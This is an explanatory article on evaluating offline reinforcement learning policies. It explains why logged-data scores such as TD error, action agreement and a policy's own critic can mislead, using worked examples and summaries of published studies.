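# Evaluating offline reinforcement learning policies: why training data and learned critics mislead, and what held-out rollouts can show

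## What the score of an offline-trained policy should measure

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make sequences of decisions. The program usually learns by trial and error. It observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts it adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase the total of these ratings. In offline reinforcement learning, the program must instead learn its rule from a fixed log of decisions that people or other programs made in the past, without taking any actions itself.

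Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, is attractive where experiments are expensive or dangerous. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives medicine as an example. The log would consist of patients' treatment histories, with the physicians' choices as the actions, because a half-trained program could not safely learn by treating patients. The paper's other examples are sales dialogue and robots that handle objects.

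An offline-trained policy has no track record when training ends, because training involves no contact with the environment. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the classical aim as deploying the policy directly as a final product, with no plan to correct it through further experience. Someone therefore has to decide whether to deploy it, often using a score that did not come from real use. How far to trust that score depends first on what it should measure.

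### Return, value and cost

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the probability of what comes next is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. Real observations, such as a patient's chart, often leave out relevant information. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2023) acknowledge in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* that most work in the field makes the assumption anyway.

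A policy is a rule that gives the probability of taking each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a courtyard in three steps and can move slowly or fast at each. In one logged episode it moves slowly throughout and collects rewards of 2, 0 and 10, the last for getting through a door. The return is the sum of the rewards, here 12. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return is 2 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 10.1. Papers use both measures, and they can rank policies differently because discounting gives earlier rewards more weight.

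A return belongs to one episode. A policy's value, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$, is its expected return, the average over all the episodes it might produce:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, counting from zero. Suppose someone locks the door in one episode out of five, and the last reward is then 0. Moving slowly yields a discounted return of 10.1 in four episodes out of five and 2 in the fifth, so the value of the slow policy is 0.8 × 10.1 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.48. No single episode ever returns 8.48. For this reason Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, treat each real episode as one noisy draw when they count the episodes that tuning consumes.

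Many applications also need to limit harms such as collisions or overdoses. A constrained MDP adds a cost to each step, and the cost return is the sum of the costs over an episode. If the robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever it passes within a metre of a pedestrian, and this happens only at the second step, its cost return is 1, or 0.9 with discounting. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both define the task as maximising the expected return while keeping the expected cost return at or below a threshold called the cost limit.

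### The log and the critic

The log is a set of transitions, each recording a state, the action taken, the reward, the cost if anyone measured it, and the next state. The behaviour policy is whoever or whatever chose those actions, and the evaluated policy is the one whose performance is in question. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) allows for several behaviour policies in one dataset, which is surely the normal case in a hospital, where many doctors contribute to the same records. Prudencio and colleagues treat the behaviour policy as unknown and warn that it is hard to reconstruct when the data comes from people, hand-designed controllers or a mixture.

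Many training methods learn a second function alongside the policy. This function, the critic, takes a state $s$ and an action $a$ and returns $Q(s,a)$, a prediction of the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following the policy from then on. Critics rest on the Bellman equation, which splits a long sum into one step and the rest:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')\,\big]$$

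Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the action the policy $\pi$ takes there. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action.

The robot's Q-values can be calculated backwards from the third step. There, moving slowly brings 10 with probability 0.8, so its Q-value is 8. At the second step the Q-value is 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and at the first it is 2 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 8.48, which matches the value of the slow policy. In general, averaging the true Q-values over starting states and the policy's first actions gives $J(\pi)$.

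An exact critic would make evaluation trivial. In practice, training adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the Bellman equation roughly agree on the logged transitions. The right-hand side includes the network's own output at the next state, so the target it is trained to fit depends partly on its own predictions.

### Why a held-back part of the log is not a test set

Supervised learning trains a model to predict labels from labelled examples, and a simple way to evaluate the model is to count its errors on examples held back from training. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains why this works. For a fixed classifier, the error rate on $n$ independent held-back examples differs from the true rate by at most $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 10,000 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, this bound is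 about 1.4 percentage points. The bound holds however the classifier works, because the classifier's guesses don't change the photographs' labels.

A reward depends on the action, and the log records rewards only for the actions that the behaviour policy took. Suppose the behaviour policy moved a robot slowly at both of the first two steps, while the trained policy moves it slowly at the first and fast at the second. The log contains the outcome of moving slowly at the second step, but not of moving fast. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the consequences of untried actions are unknown and that there is no way to try them offline.

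Averaging the returns of held-out episodes gives a sound estimate of the value of the behaviour policy, not the trained policy. Tang and Wiens point out that the returns observed in a validation set of medical records cannot score a new treatment policy, because that policy may choose a different treatment from the same state. A true equivalent of validation performance would require running the new policy on patients.

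Critics are similarly hard to check, because the log records rewards and a Q-value depends on everything that would happen afterwards. If the log also listed the true Q-value of every recorded state and action, one could hold out a fifth of the episodes and compute the critic's mean squared error on them, as *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (2023) observes. *Understanding the World Through Action* (2021) makes the general point that offline reinforcement learning has no equivalent of supervised learning's validation set.

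Different actions also lead to different states. A fast move at the second step may bring the robot to a corner of the courtyard that no logged episode visited, so the log has no outcome there even for a slow move. Levine and colleagues call such "what if" questions counterfactual and regard them as unavoidable, since a policy must act differently from the log to do better than it.

### Coverage

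How much this matters depends on how far the evaluated policy departs from the log. Coverage is the extent to which the log contains the states the evaluated policy would reach and the actions it would take. To measure it, Jiang and Xie take each pair of state and action and divide how often the evaluated policy would produce it by how often it appears in the log, with both expressed as frequencies. The largest ratio is the concentrability coefficient. A coefficient of 1 means the log has the same mix of states and actions as the policy's own episodes. A coefficient of 50 means some pair is fifty times rarer in the log than it would be under the policy. If the policy would reach a pair that the log never contains, the coefficient is infinite.

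The robot's log has no fast move at the second step, but a critic for the new policy must still assign that move a value. If the network returns 14, the Bellman equation gives the first step a value of 2 + 0.9 × 14 = 14.6. If it returns 4, the first step is worth 5.6. Both critics can satisfy the equation on every logged transition.

Coverage depends on the policy, so the same log can cover a cautious policy well and a bold one not at all. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) describes offline coverage as inherited from the behaviour policy, so the learner cannot improve it and can only guard against its gaps.

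Methods differ in what they need the log to cover. Jiang and Xie give an example with one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy picks between the actions at random and the evaluated policy always takes the first. Half of all logged transitions show that action, so the coefficient is 2, and a moderately large log is enough for a method that works with single transitions. But if episodes last 20 steps, only about one logged episode in a million agrees with the evaluated policy throughout, so a method that needs whole matching episodes has almost no data to use. Assumptions can also make up for missing data. If the Q-values are weighted sums of known features, and some further conditions hold, the log only needs enough variation in those features, and an estimate can be sound even where the raw ratio is infinite.

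### Three questions an evaluation may answer

A score can estimate a policy's value, a number on the same scale as the return, and the obvious test of the estimate is how close it is to the true value. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates this value from data that another policy collected. The value matters whenever a policy is compared with something outside the set of candidates. Steier's example is a policy learned from hospital records, which should be used only if someone can certify, with a stated confidence, that it improves on the status quo. The status quo's value, at least, can be computed directly from the log. Finding a policy that improves on the status quo may also be the more tractable goal. *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (2026) notes that, with finite logged data, learning an optimal policy can be fundamentally harder than identifying a provably better one.

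A team choosing among thirty policies trained with different settings needs a reliable ranking more than it needs an accurate value for each policy. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) scores rankings by rank correlation and by regret at $k$, which is the true value of the best policy in the whole set minus the true value of the best policy among the $k$ with the highest estimates. *π2vec* (2023) also uses correlation and regret for selecting policies, but uses normalised absolute error for estimating their values.

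An estimator with no error would rank policies perfectly, but otherwise a smaller error does not guarantee a better choice. Suppose three policies have true values of 50, 60 and 70. An estimator that returns 150, 160 and 170 is off by 100 every time and still picks the best policy. One that returns 58, 62 and 61 is never off by more than 9, but it ranks the second policy first, for a regret of 10.

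Evaluators must decide what a cost limit applies to before they can estimate whether a policy respects it. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) calls an episode unsafe when its own summed cost exceeds the limit, and a policy safe when its expected cost is within the limit. A safe policy can therefore produce unsafe episodes. Under a limit of 5, a policy with a cost of 0 in nine episodes out of ten and 20 in the tenth has an expected cost of 2, so it counts as safe, although one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. A policy with a cost of 4 in every episode has twice the expected cost but never produces an unsafe episode. Both policies fail the requirement in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that expected discounted cost be exactly zero. Since costs cannot be negative, this requirement rules out any violation that has a positive probability.

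An average can hide variation between episodes in return as well as in cost. *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020) points out that safety-critical users may care about the variance of a policy's return, and suggests ranking policies with scores based on conditional value at risk, the average return over the worst fraction of episodes.

An estimate of expected cost return can rank policies correctly and still be too inaccurate to show whether a policy meets a cost limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and the estimate is 3 too low for every policy. The ranking is still correct, but a policy whose true expected cost return is 27 is estimated at 24 and wrongly accepted. The same error is harmless for a policy whose true value is 10, so the accuracy needed depends on how close the policy is to the limit.

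### Where the scores come from

Scores differ in the data used to compute them and in whether the policy was trained to maximise them. The second difference matters because maximising a score can produce policies that perform well, but also policies whose scores overestimate their performance. Choosing the highest-scoring of many finished policies carries the same risk to a lesser degree.

In the table, fitted Q evaluation (FQE) means holding the policy fixed and fitting a new critic to it from the log. A learned dynamics model, or world model, is trained on the log to predict the next state and often the reward. A held-out rollout is an episode of the fixed policy in the real environment that is not used to train or choose the policy.

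| Source of the score | Data it uses | Did training optimise the policy against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Error on logged transitions | Logged transitions, from the training part or a held-back part | Yes if the policy imitates logged actions; indirectly if it follows a critic that training fits to them |
| The policy's own critic | The training log | Yes |
| Separately fitted critic (FQE) | The log, preferably a held-back part | No, unless its scores also choose the policy |
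| Reweighted logged episodes | Whole logged episodes, plus both policies' action probabilities | Usually not, unless its scores also choose the policy |
| Learned dynamics model | The log, then simulated episodes | Yes if the policy trained inside the same model |
| Learned cost estimate | Logged costs or safety labels | Yes if training used it to enforce the limit |
| Held-out rollouts | New episodes in the real environment | No |

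## Why low error on the logged transitions does not show a good policy

The scores that are easiest to compute need no data beyond the log. One is the average return of the logged episodes, which measures the behaviour policy and is therefore the same for every new policy being evaluated. Two others, action agreement and temporal-difference error, do depend on the trained policy or critic.

Action agreement measures how closely the evaluated policy imitates the logged behavior, as the share of logged states in which it would choose the logged action. For continuous actions, such as the joint angles of a robot arm, evaluators measure imitation by the average distance between the policy's action and the logged one.

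Temporal-difference (TD) error measures whether a critic is consistent with itself. For one logged transition it is

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',a')\big)$$

where $a'$ is the action the evaluated policy would take in the next state $s'$. The Bellman error of a state and action is the average of $\delta$ over all the rewards and next states that could follow. Evaluators usually square the errors and average them over the log.

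A policy can do well on these scores but badly in the environment for two unrelated reasons. The network may have memorised the log, which held-out episodes will reveal. Or the log may lack the actions the policy takes, in which case the held-out episodes will lack them too.

### Overfitting, and why to split by episode

A large network can fit a small log almost exactly and learn little that carries over to new episodes. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) held back 2,000 expert episodes, about two million transitions, and tracked the error on them during training. The gap between training and held-out error was wider for smaller training logs. With only 5,000 training samples, the network that chooses actions had the lowest training error and the highest held-out error. Similarly, in Cowling's *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot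 Success?* (2026), models trained on 12 demonstrations had the lowest training error in the study and succeeded least often on a robot arm.

The check takes little compute, but *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) notes that standard offline algorithms rarely include it and often run a fixed number of updates instead. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a warning sign of overfitting that needs no held-out data. It applies to conservative Q-learning, a method that pushes down the Q-values of actions outside the log. If the average Q-value on logged actions is low and keeps falling during training, the run is probably overfitting.

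The held-out data should consist of whole episodes. Consecutive transitions are nearly duplicates, because a camera image changes little in a thirtieth of a second and each transition ends in the state where the next one starts. A random split of individual transitions therefore leaves most held-out transitions with near neighbours in the training data, and a network that memorised those neighbours will appear to generalise.

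*Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) measured this kind of leak outside reinforcement learning, in models that take overlapping windows of sensor data as input. When each window of 700 samples starts one sample after the last, neighbouring windows share 99.86% of their samples. Under a random split, increasing the shift between window starts from 2 samples to 100 lowered precision by a median of 0.256 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that drop occurs because a larger shift leaves fewer windows to train on.

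As a general rule, the held-out unit should resemble what the model will be used on. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) applies this rule to drones, where the unit is a new flight. For a clinical model the unit is a new patient, so a team whose hospital log includes repeat admissions should probably split the log by patient.

Splitting by episode leaves few independent units, so luck matters a good deal. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) has about 2,000 transitions in its dataset but only 35 episodes, which it divides into folds of 12, 12 and 11. In an example from *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), only three logged episodes reach the high return that a good policy would reproduce. A random half-and-half split puts all three on the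 same side 24.6% of the time, and the wrong policy is then selected. To address this, the paper repeats the split many times and averages the validation scores.

### What no split of the log reveals

Suppose every episode starts in state A, where the only action, "go", leads to state B with a reward of 0. In every logged episode the behaviour policy then went right at B, received a reward of 1, and the episode ended. The evaluated policy goes left at B. The critic has two equations to satisfy:

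$$Q(B,\text{right}) = 1, \qquad Q(A,\text{go}) = 0 + \gamma\,Q(B,\text{left})$$

The log does not determine $Q(B,\text{left})$, so a network can output any value $c$ for it. If the network also outputs $Q(A,\text{go}) = \gamma c$, the Bellman error is zero on all the data, whatever $c$ is. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a network that outputs 10 for going left estimates the policy's value as 9, and one that outputs −10 estimates it as −9. If going left actually ends the episode with no reward, the policy's true value is 0.

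Held-out episodes don't help, because the behaviour policy goes right at B in those too. A log a thousand times larger wouldn't help either, as long as the behaviour policy never goes left there. The value of $c$ depends on how the network extrapolates, and a policy trained to maximise the critic will favour unseen actions that the critic overrates.

The policies agree at A and differ at B, so action agreement is 50%. This shows that the policy departs from the logged actions, but not whether going left is better or worse than going right.

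### Low Bellman error with large value error

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) proved the general version of this in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. If the policy could lead from some logged state-action pair to a pair missing from the log, then infinitely many wrong critics satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on all the data, and the error in a logged pair's value can be arbitrarily large. Conversely, in the example above, a critic with $Q(A,\text{go}) = 0$ and $c = 10$ values the policy correctly but has a Bellman error of −9 at A.

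Their other result holds even when no data is missing. Write $\Delta$ for the value error, the critic's output minus the true Q-value. Subtracting the true Bellman equation from the critic's version gives

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

where $\epsilon$ is the Bellman error. Value errors with the same sign therefore largely cancel. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a critic that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic whose errors are +1 or −1 at random also has an average absolute Bellman error of 1, because the expected error at the next step is zero. The two critics look equally good, though one is a hundred times more accurate. In general, at this discount factor, an average absolute Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

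Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks behave like this by training critics for fixed expert policies on five simulated locomotion tasks. The logs came from each expert or from increasingly noisy versions of it. They used two training methods: Bellman residual minimisation, which adjusts both sides of the equation to reduce the Bellman error directly, and FQE, which holds the right-hand side fixed while it fits the left. The tasks are deterministic, so TD error and Bellman error are the same. Both errors below come from separate test data collected by the same behaviour policy, and the value error is a fraction of the policy's average true value.

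| Task and log | Residual minimisation: squared Bellman error | Residual minimisation: value error | FQE: squared Bellman error | FQE: value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, most noise | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, most noise | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On HalfCheetah, moving from the expert's own data to the noisiest log cut the Bellman error of residual minimisation by a factor of ten but raised its value error from 3% to 50%. On all 25 noisy logs, residual minimisation had the lower Bellman error and the higher value error of the two critics, so anyone choosing between them by Bellman error on held-out data would have picked the one with less accurate value estimates.

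Bellman error did correlate strongly with value error when the critics came from a single training method and the data came from the policy's own episodes. This may explain a more favourable result in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (2023), which compared ways of regularising a critic on four control tasks. The regularisation method with the lowest held-out TD error ranked first in online performance on three tasks and near the top on the fourth.

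### When Bellman error can help to choose a policy

Randomness in the environment also distorts the squared TD error. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains that the average squared TD error equals the average squared Bellman error plus the variance of $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. That variance depends on the critic, so the squared TD error favours critics that give similar values to the possible next states.

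A critic with wrong values can have a lower squared TD error than one with the true values, however much held-out data is used to measure it. For example, suppose a state leads with equal probability to a good state, where the episode ends with a reward of 10, or a bad one, where it ends with 0. Without discounting, the true values of the three states are 5, 10 and 0. A critic with these values is always off by 5 at the first step and by 0 at the second, so its squared TD errors add up to 25 per episode. A critic that instead values the good state at 7.5 and the bad one at 2.5 is off by 2.5 at each step, for a total of 12.5.

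This may partly explain why TD error ranked policies poorly in Tang and Wiens's sepsis simulator, where treatments have random effects. The rank correlation between TD error and true value was below 0.3, even though the behaviour policy chose treatments uniformly at random, which gives unusually good coverage. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* also found TD error ineffective for ranking.

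*Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* argues that the Bellman error can still be useful for choosing among policies, despite this record. Its method, supervised Bellman validation, trains a second network for each candidate critic to predict $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ from the state and action. This network learns the average target for each state and action, so the gap between its prediction and the critic's value estimates the true Bellman error without the variance term. Because the targets stay fixed, a team can tune the network on held-out episodes like any supervised model.

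The paper identifies three conditions for choosing well among candidates. The log must cover the states and actions broadly, the estimate of the Bellman error must be accurate, and at least one candidate must have a low error. Broad coverage removes the problem in the A/B example, because a logged left turn would give $c$ its own equation. A four-state test problem showed the need for a good candidate. Among critics with high Bellman errors, the one with the lowest error led to a return of 0.185, while the best available critic led to 0.953.

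On four Atari games, the method chose from 100 networks per dataset. On a scale where 0% means picking the five worst policies and 100% the five best, it averaged between 65% and 95% depending on the game, compared with 47% to 87% for plain squared TD error. It took almost a week per Atari dataset on six high-end graphics processors. It also assumes discrete actions and can't tune actor-critic methods, which train a separate network to choose actions.

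Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, derive similar conditions but are less optimistic about meeting them. Their guarantee requires data that cover an optimal policy as well as every candidate policy. It also requires a candidate critic close to the optimal one, which a team often cannot verify offline. Liu and colleagues give the example of a critic that multiplies every optimal Q-value by 100. It ranks the actions perfectly, so its policy is optimal, but its Bellman error is huge, and a noisy copy of the optimal critic has a lower error.

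In their own tests on two of the same Atari games, neither their Bellman-error method nor FQE consistently beat a random choice. Among early-stage Breakout candidates, the Bellman-error method tended to pick critics with little training, which have small errors because their outputs are small. These results conflict with the earlier Atari result, possibly because the tests used 1 million transitions rather than 12.5 million and the candidates did not include the deeper networks that produced the low-error critics in the earlier study.

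Newer methods avoid squaring the TD errors, so random fluctuations cancel rather than adding up. In *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) multiply each candidate's TD errors by the Q-values of every candidate in turn, average each set of products over the log, and keep the candidate whose largest average is closest to zero. Their guarantee assumes that the true critic is among the candidates and that a matrix condition, which acts as a coverage requirement, holds.

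Van der Laan and colleagues multiply by the difference between two candidates instead. If one candidate is correct, this difference equals the other's value error. Their guarantee allows every candidate to be somewhat wrong, but it needs a condition on the log and the policy that can fail when the two diverge. Reweighting the data can remove the need for that condition, but it requires estimating the weights.

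In the simulated Hopper task, the selector's average error in estimating a policy's value was 1.78, compared with 6.75 for squared TD error. When the data had poor coverage, the errors were 5.26 and 12.02. On a harder benchmark of four simulated robots, the selector's average error was 60% of the gap between the best and worst policies, compared with 73% for squared TD error. An error of 60% is still too large to justify deploying a policy based on the estimate.

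### High agreement with logged actions

A policy that agrees with the log in 98% of states can still depart from the logged behaviour in most episodes. If its disagreements are independent, the chance that it matches throughout a 100-step episode is $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, so about 87% of its episodes would contain at least one departure. After a departure, the policy may be in states where nobody has measured its agreement. The score also counts all disagreements equally, whether they lead to a harmless detour or a collision.

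Cowling tested how well action error on 25 held-out demonstrations predicts success on a real robot, using 930 attempts to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The policies came from imitation learning, where the whole aim is to match the demonstrator. The type of policy with the lowest held-out error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of those 110 attempts the arm never left its rest pose. The held-out demonstrations could not include this failure because the demonstrator always moved.

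Part of the reversal came from scoring different policies over different numbers of future steps. But two policies scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors, 4.98 and 5.11, yet succeeded in 38% and 73% of attempts, respectively. Nearly all of the difference in success came from attempts in which the arm never started. Within one type of policy, lower error went with more success, though no more strongly than the number of training demonstrations alone would predict.

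When the errors occur also matters. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, point out that a robot arm carrying a bottle can take many good paths, while the grasp leaves little room for error. The carrying phase is long, so it dominates the average error. Over 27 policies in simulation, the rank correlation between ordinary action error and success was −0.61, where −1 would be ideal. Among policies that differed only in the amount of training data, it was +0.90, so policies with higher error tended to succeed more. Measuring error only at critical moments, and aligning the timing of predicted and demonstrated actions, improved the correlation across all 27 policies to −0.87. Huang, Zheng and colleagues still regard real rollouts as the standard.

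A reinforcement learning policy is also supposed to differ from the log where it can do better, and a measure of agreement counts those differences as errors. This problem is widespread in research on recommender systems, which choose the films, products or articles to show a user. The usual offline test, next-item prediction, takes a user's past interactions and checks whether the system ranks the item they chose next near the top. *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation* (2023) found 24 papers that evaluated sequential recommenders of this kind offline, and 22 of them used next-item prediction.

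The paper objects that the test evaluates only one step ahead, while reinforcement learning is used to account for how a recommendation affects what the user does later. The test therefore doesn't reward a system for keeping users interested for months by varying its suggestions. It also favours systems that copy whatever produced the log. Users could only choose from what they saw, so recommending a better item that they were never shown counts as a mistake.

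The paper's remaining objection concerns safety in deployment. Suppose the logged item ranks second out of 10,000, behind an item the user never saw, whose Q-value is far too high. A test that checks whether the logged item is in the top ten would count this as a success, but a deployed system that shows one item at a time would show the overrated item.

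## Why a policy's own critic overstates its return

When a method trains a critic, averaging the critic's output over the logged starting states and the policy's first actions gives a predicted return with little extra computation. As the A/B example showed, the log can leave some of the Q-values behind that prediction undetermined. Training the policy against the critic biases the resulting errors upwards. If they were too low as often as too high, they would partly cancel, and the average might still be usable.

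### How small errors grow into a large one

The errors begin with actions that are rare in the log or missing from it. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) calls this problem extrapolation error and traces it to several causes. If the log has no data for an action, its Q-value depends on how the network extrapolates from similar logged actions. If the environment is random, a few logged outcomes can misrepresent how often each next state follows. Training also gives the most weight to the most common transitions, so the network may fit the new policy's preferred actions badly even if the log contains some of them.

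The policy then selects among these errors. Q-learning picks the action with the highest Q-value, and an actor-critic method adjusts its policy network to do roughly the same. Suppose a state offers ten actions, all worth exactly 0, and the critic's estimates have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is correct on average. But the highest of the ten is about 1.54 on average, and that is the value the critic assigns to the policy's choice. With two actions the figure is 0.56, and with a hundred it is 2.51. Researchers call this effect maximisation bias. It arises because the expected value of a maximum is never lower than the maximum of the expected values:

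$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\hat Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat Q$ is the critic's estimate. The bias is largest when the actions are about equally good. If one of the ten were worth 5, the policy would almost always choose it, and the estimate would be right on average. An error common to all ten actions doesn't add to the bias either, because it has no effect on which action comes out on top. The bias comes from using the same errors both to choose an action and to value it. A second critic with independent errors would value the chosen action at 0 on average.

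The Bellman equation then carries the bias back to earlier states. The training target for a logged transition is $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is an action that the policy chose for its high estimate. Suppose this adds 0.1 to every target. Each Q-value then contains its own error of 0.1, plus 0.99 times the error at the next step, and so on:

$$0.1 \times (1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99} = 10$$

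With ten equally good actions, errors with a standard deviation of only about 0.065 are enough to cause a bias of 0.1. The accumulated bias depends strongly on the discount factor, and would be 1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ rather than the 10 reached at $\gamma = 0.99$. The overestimate is hard to detect from the log because value errors with the same sign largely cancel in the Bellman error.

Sometimes the estimate never settles, because raising one Q-value in a network tends to raise the values of similar actions too. Suppose a logged action earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, but the policy prefers an unlogged action whose estimated value is always 2% higher. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of training replaces the logged action's value $q$ with $1 + 0.99 \times 1.02\,q$. Since 0.99 × 1.02 is slightly more than 1, $q$ grows without limit. Starting from 0, it exceeds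 1.7 million after a thousand rounds, although no policy can have a value above 100 if rewards never exceed 1.

A program that learns by trial and error tends to correct such mistakes, because it tries the overrated action, adds the disappointing result to its data, and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that extrapolation error may even help in that setting by encouraging exploration. In offline training, the policy never takes the action, so no new result corrects the estimate.

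### Early measurements

Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an actor-critic method called DDPG offline on three kinds of log, each with about a million transitions. The first contained everything another DDPG agent did during training, with a lot of random exploration. For the second, the offline agent trained alongside the agent collecting the data, and both learned from the same transitions. The third came from a trained expert. During training, they plotted the critic's estimates against the returns the policy earned when they ran it.

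In all three cases the estimates were unstable or diverged, and the offline agent performed much worse than the agent that had collected the data. The second log gives the clearest evidence about the cause, because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, but only the agent collecting the data could try the actions it overrated. Its value estimates were stable, and it outperformed the offline agent in every trial. Even with the expert's log, the offline agent soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that its critic overrated. Its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

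Their remedy, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), limits which actions the policy can choose. A generative model trained on the log proposes actions that the behaviour policy might have taken in the current state, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ reduces to imitation if there is a single proposal and no adjustment, and to ordinary Q-learning, with its bias, if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. In the Hopper tests, BCQ's value estimates stayed stable, and its policies matched or beat the behaviour policy.

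According to the theory behind BCQ, a log from a deterministic environment with finitely many states allows an exact evaluation of a policy, whatever the rewards, if and only if it contains at least one example of every state-action pair the policy would reach. In a random environment, an exact evaluation may need infinitely many examples. BCQ therefore makes its critic more reliable largely by narrowing the range of policies the critic has to evaluate.

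Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured the errors in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* by subtracting each policy's true discounted return from the return its critic predicted, on three Hopper logs. The medium log comes from a single policy, while the other two combine data from several. They tested their own method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), along with critics that use the lowest estimate from an ensemble, and BEAR, which keeps the policy close to the logged actions.

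| Hopper log | CQL | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | −7.48 | +26 trillion | +885,000 | +4.32 |
| Mixed | −10.93 | +15 million | +2,470 | +1,399 |
| Medium-expert | −43.20 | +3.7 million | +24,050 | +65.93 |

Errors in the millions and trillions are consistent with runaway growth. Staying near the log helps but isn't always enough, since BEAR, which stays near the log, had an error of about 4 on one log and 1,400 on another.

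### What a pessimistic critic guarantees

CQL was the only method whose predictions stayed below the true return on all three logs. If training can make a critic underestimate the return, a team could perhaps treat its predictions as a lower bound.

CQL adds a penalty, with weight $\alpha$, that lowers the Q-values of actions the policy would take and raises those of logged actions. If the critic is a table with one entry for each state and action, and the policy is held fixed, each round of training sets

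$$Q(s,a) = \text{target}(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy. An action that the new policy takes more often than the behaviour policy did gets a lower value than its target, and one that it takes less often gets a higher value. Averaged over the new policy's own actions, the adjustment is never upwards.

Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, then with a chosen probability, this critic's estimate of the policy's value is no higher than the true value at any logged state. The guarantee applies to the average Q-value over the policy's actions, so the Q-value of a single action can still be too high.

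The proof makes assumptions that a real application may not meet. It assumes that the behaviour policy sometimes took every available action in each logged state, that the critic can represent each update exactly, and that the policy changes slowly if it is still changing as the critic trains. Kumar and colleagues extended the result to linear critics and some idealised neural networks, but left a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. The required $\alpha$ also depends on how variable the rewards and transitions are, which a team would have to estimate. In the robot experiments, an automatic procedure tuned $\alpha$ during training instead. The negative errors in the table are therefore an experimental finding that may not hold on another task.

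Even a valid lower bound can be a poor estimate, because its distance from the true value varies between policies. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) equates this gap, when there is no approximation error, with the Pearson $\chi^2$ divergence between the policy and the behaviour policy. The divergence measures how much their action probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

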